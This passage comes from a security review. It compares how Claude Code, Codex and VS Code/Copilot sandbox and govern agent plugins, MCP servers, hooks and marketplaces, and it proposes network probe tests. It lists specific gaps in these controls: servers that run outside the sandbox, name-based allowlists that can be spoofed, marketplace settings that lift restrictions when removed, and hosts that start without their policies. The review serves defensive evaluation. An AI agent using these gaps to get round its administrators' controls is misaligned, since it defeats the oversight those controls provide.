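| What do network limits cover? | Sandboxed shell commands, under one shared list | Commands and the programs they start, under one shared policy | Each sandboxed local server separately |
| How does the host approve calls? | Rules, then a prompt or a model reviewer | Settings for each server and tool | Prompts, but automatic approval for sandboxed servers |

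Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Even when it is on, local MCP servers, command hooks and plugin monitors run outside it with the user's full access. The probe's start-up code would therefore still reach the test server with the network permission off, whatever the clerk had chosen for shell commands. Anthropic's remedy is to run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime. This would protect the rest of the clerk's computer, but all the extensions inside would share one boundary, so the test with two probes would probably still fail.

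Installing one Claude Code plugin can enable another, because Claude Code turns on any plugin that an active plugin depends on, even if its publisher set it to be disabled by default. Any folder with a plugin manifest in the user's personal skills directory also loads in the next session without an installation step, so the reviewer should check whether the agent can write to that directory.

Codex separates installing from enabling more clearly. OpenAI's *Package your plugin* explains that Codex may download or refresh a plugin's files while the plugin is disabled, and that it downloads plugins from npm without running lifecycle scripts. Installing or enabling a plugin doesn't make Codex trust its hooks. But a marketplace entry can specify a range of versions, so a company that wants the install permission to cover only one version has to specify the exact version.

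It is harder to tell whether Codex confines local MCP servers. Barbaste and colleagues use Codex as their fullest example of safety controls among eleven hosts, partly because it has a sandbox on three operating systems. But OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes that sandbox as a limit on commands the model generates. In an engineering article, OpenAI writes that shell and file tools run in a sandbox while MCP servers join "under a consistent policy model". Such a policy could control which tools the model may call without limiting what the server process does. Running the probe would answer this question in a few minutes.

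OpenAI also reduces the problem by restricting its public directory, which doesn't accept plugins with lifecycle hooks and normally requires MCP servers to be remote. A plugin from that directory therefore brings much less code that starts by itself on the clerk's computer, although a skill can still include scripts. Plugins from a company's own marketplace can contain local servers, and people can install plugins with hooks manually in the desktop application.

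For tool calls, Codex users can set an approval mode for a whole server and a different one for a single tool. Codex always requires approval for a tool labelled destructive, even if the server also labels it read-only.

VS Code is the only one of the three with a documented sandbox and list of destinations for each local server. VS Code would be the best starting point if the clerk wanted to limit invoice-reader to the ledger, even though the sandbox comes with automatic approval. According to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app*, VS Code and Copilot's own clients load hooks from a Copilot-specific folder in the plugin, so a reviewer has to check that folder too.

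The table omits Cursor, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw because the evidence on them covers only a few separate points, such as Cursor's shared network list. Gemini CLI is also a poor choice for new extensions because Google is retiring it. A company considering any of these hosts should start with the network test, which shows most directly whether a server can still send data when its tool calls are refused.

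### What an organisation can control

Administrators can restrict extensions for everyone in a company. Most of their controls determine whether an extension can be installed or enabled, and few limit what it can access afterwards.

| Control | Hosts | Permission it governs |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed marketplaces | Claude Code, Copilot | Install |
| List of required or blocked plugins | Copilot | Install, and possibly enable |
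| List of approved or denied MCP servers | Claude Code, Codex, Copilot | Enable |
| Company-managed hooks only | Codex | Enable, for hooks |
| Company list of network destinations | Claude Code, Codex | Network, for sandboxed commands only |
| Limits on approval settings | Codex, Copilot | Call, in part |

None of these controls lets a company grant build permission to a single package. A company that needs to build invoice-reader's PDF library has to handle that through its package manager or build the library centrally.

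Claude Code and Copilot both name their list of allowed marketplaces `strictKnownMarketplaces`. According to PromptArmor, omitting the setting in Claude Code allows every marketplace, while an empty list blocks them all. An administrator who removes the last entry and then deletes the empty setting would lift the restriction. Claude Code applies the list to updates as well as new installations, so an unlisted marketplace that a user added before the policy can't keep supplying plugins.

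Approving a marketplace can also approve plugins added to it later. OpenAI warns that importing a marketplace into a ChatGPT workspace adds every valid plugin without a separate approval for each. Automatic daily updates are on for new marketplaces and can add more plugins, which are initially available for users to install. An attacker who gained control of the marketplace repository could therefore offer a new plugin to the whole company within a day. Importing doesn't connect anyone's accounts, and administrators can adjust a new plugin's settings once they notice it.

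With Copilot, a project's repository can enable plugins by default, but GitHub states that the repository can't enable a plugin the company has blocked or bypass a marketplace restriction. The company can also approve or block MCP servers by address, command or name. Matching by name is the weakest check because a different server can use the same name.

Codex requires both the name and the identity of an MCP server to match the company's list. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* defines a local server's identity by its start command, and its example contains only a program name. If the check ignores the arguments, approving a server started with `npx` would also approve any other npm package started under the same server name. The reviewer can test this by changing the package name in the probe's start command. Approving the path to an installed program instead avoids the problem.

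These lists don't limit what an approved extension can do. If the company adds invoice-reader to Claude Code's list, the server runs with the clerk's full access, even if the company also has a network list.

A host can also start without its controls. Codex can download a company's requirements from OpenAI when an employee signs in. If the download fails and the computer has no valid saved copy, Codex continues without them. An administrator can avoid depending on the download by putting the requirements in a file on each computer or sending them through device-management software. To test the download method, the reviewer should block the download on a new computer and try to start a probe that the company has banned. If the probe starts, the company needs to put the ban on the computer before the clerk first opens Codex.
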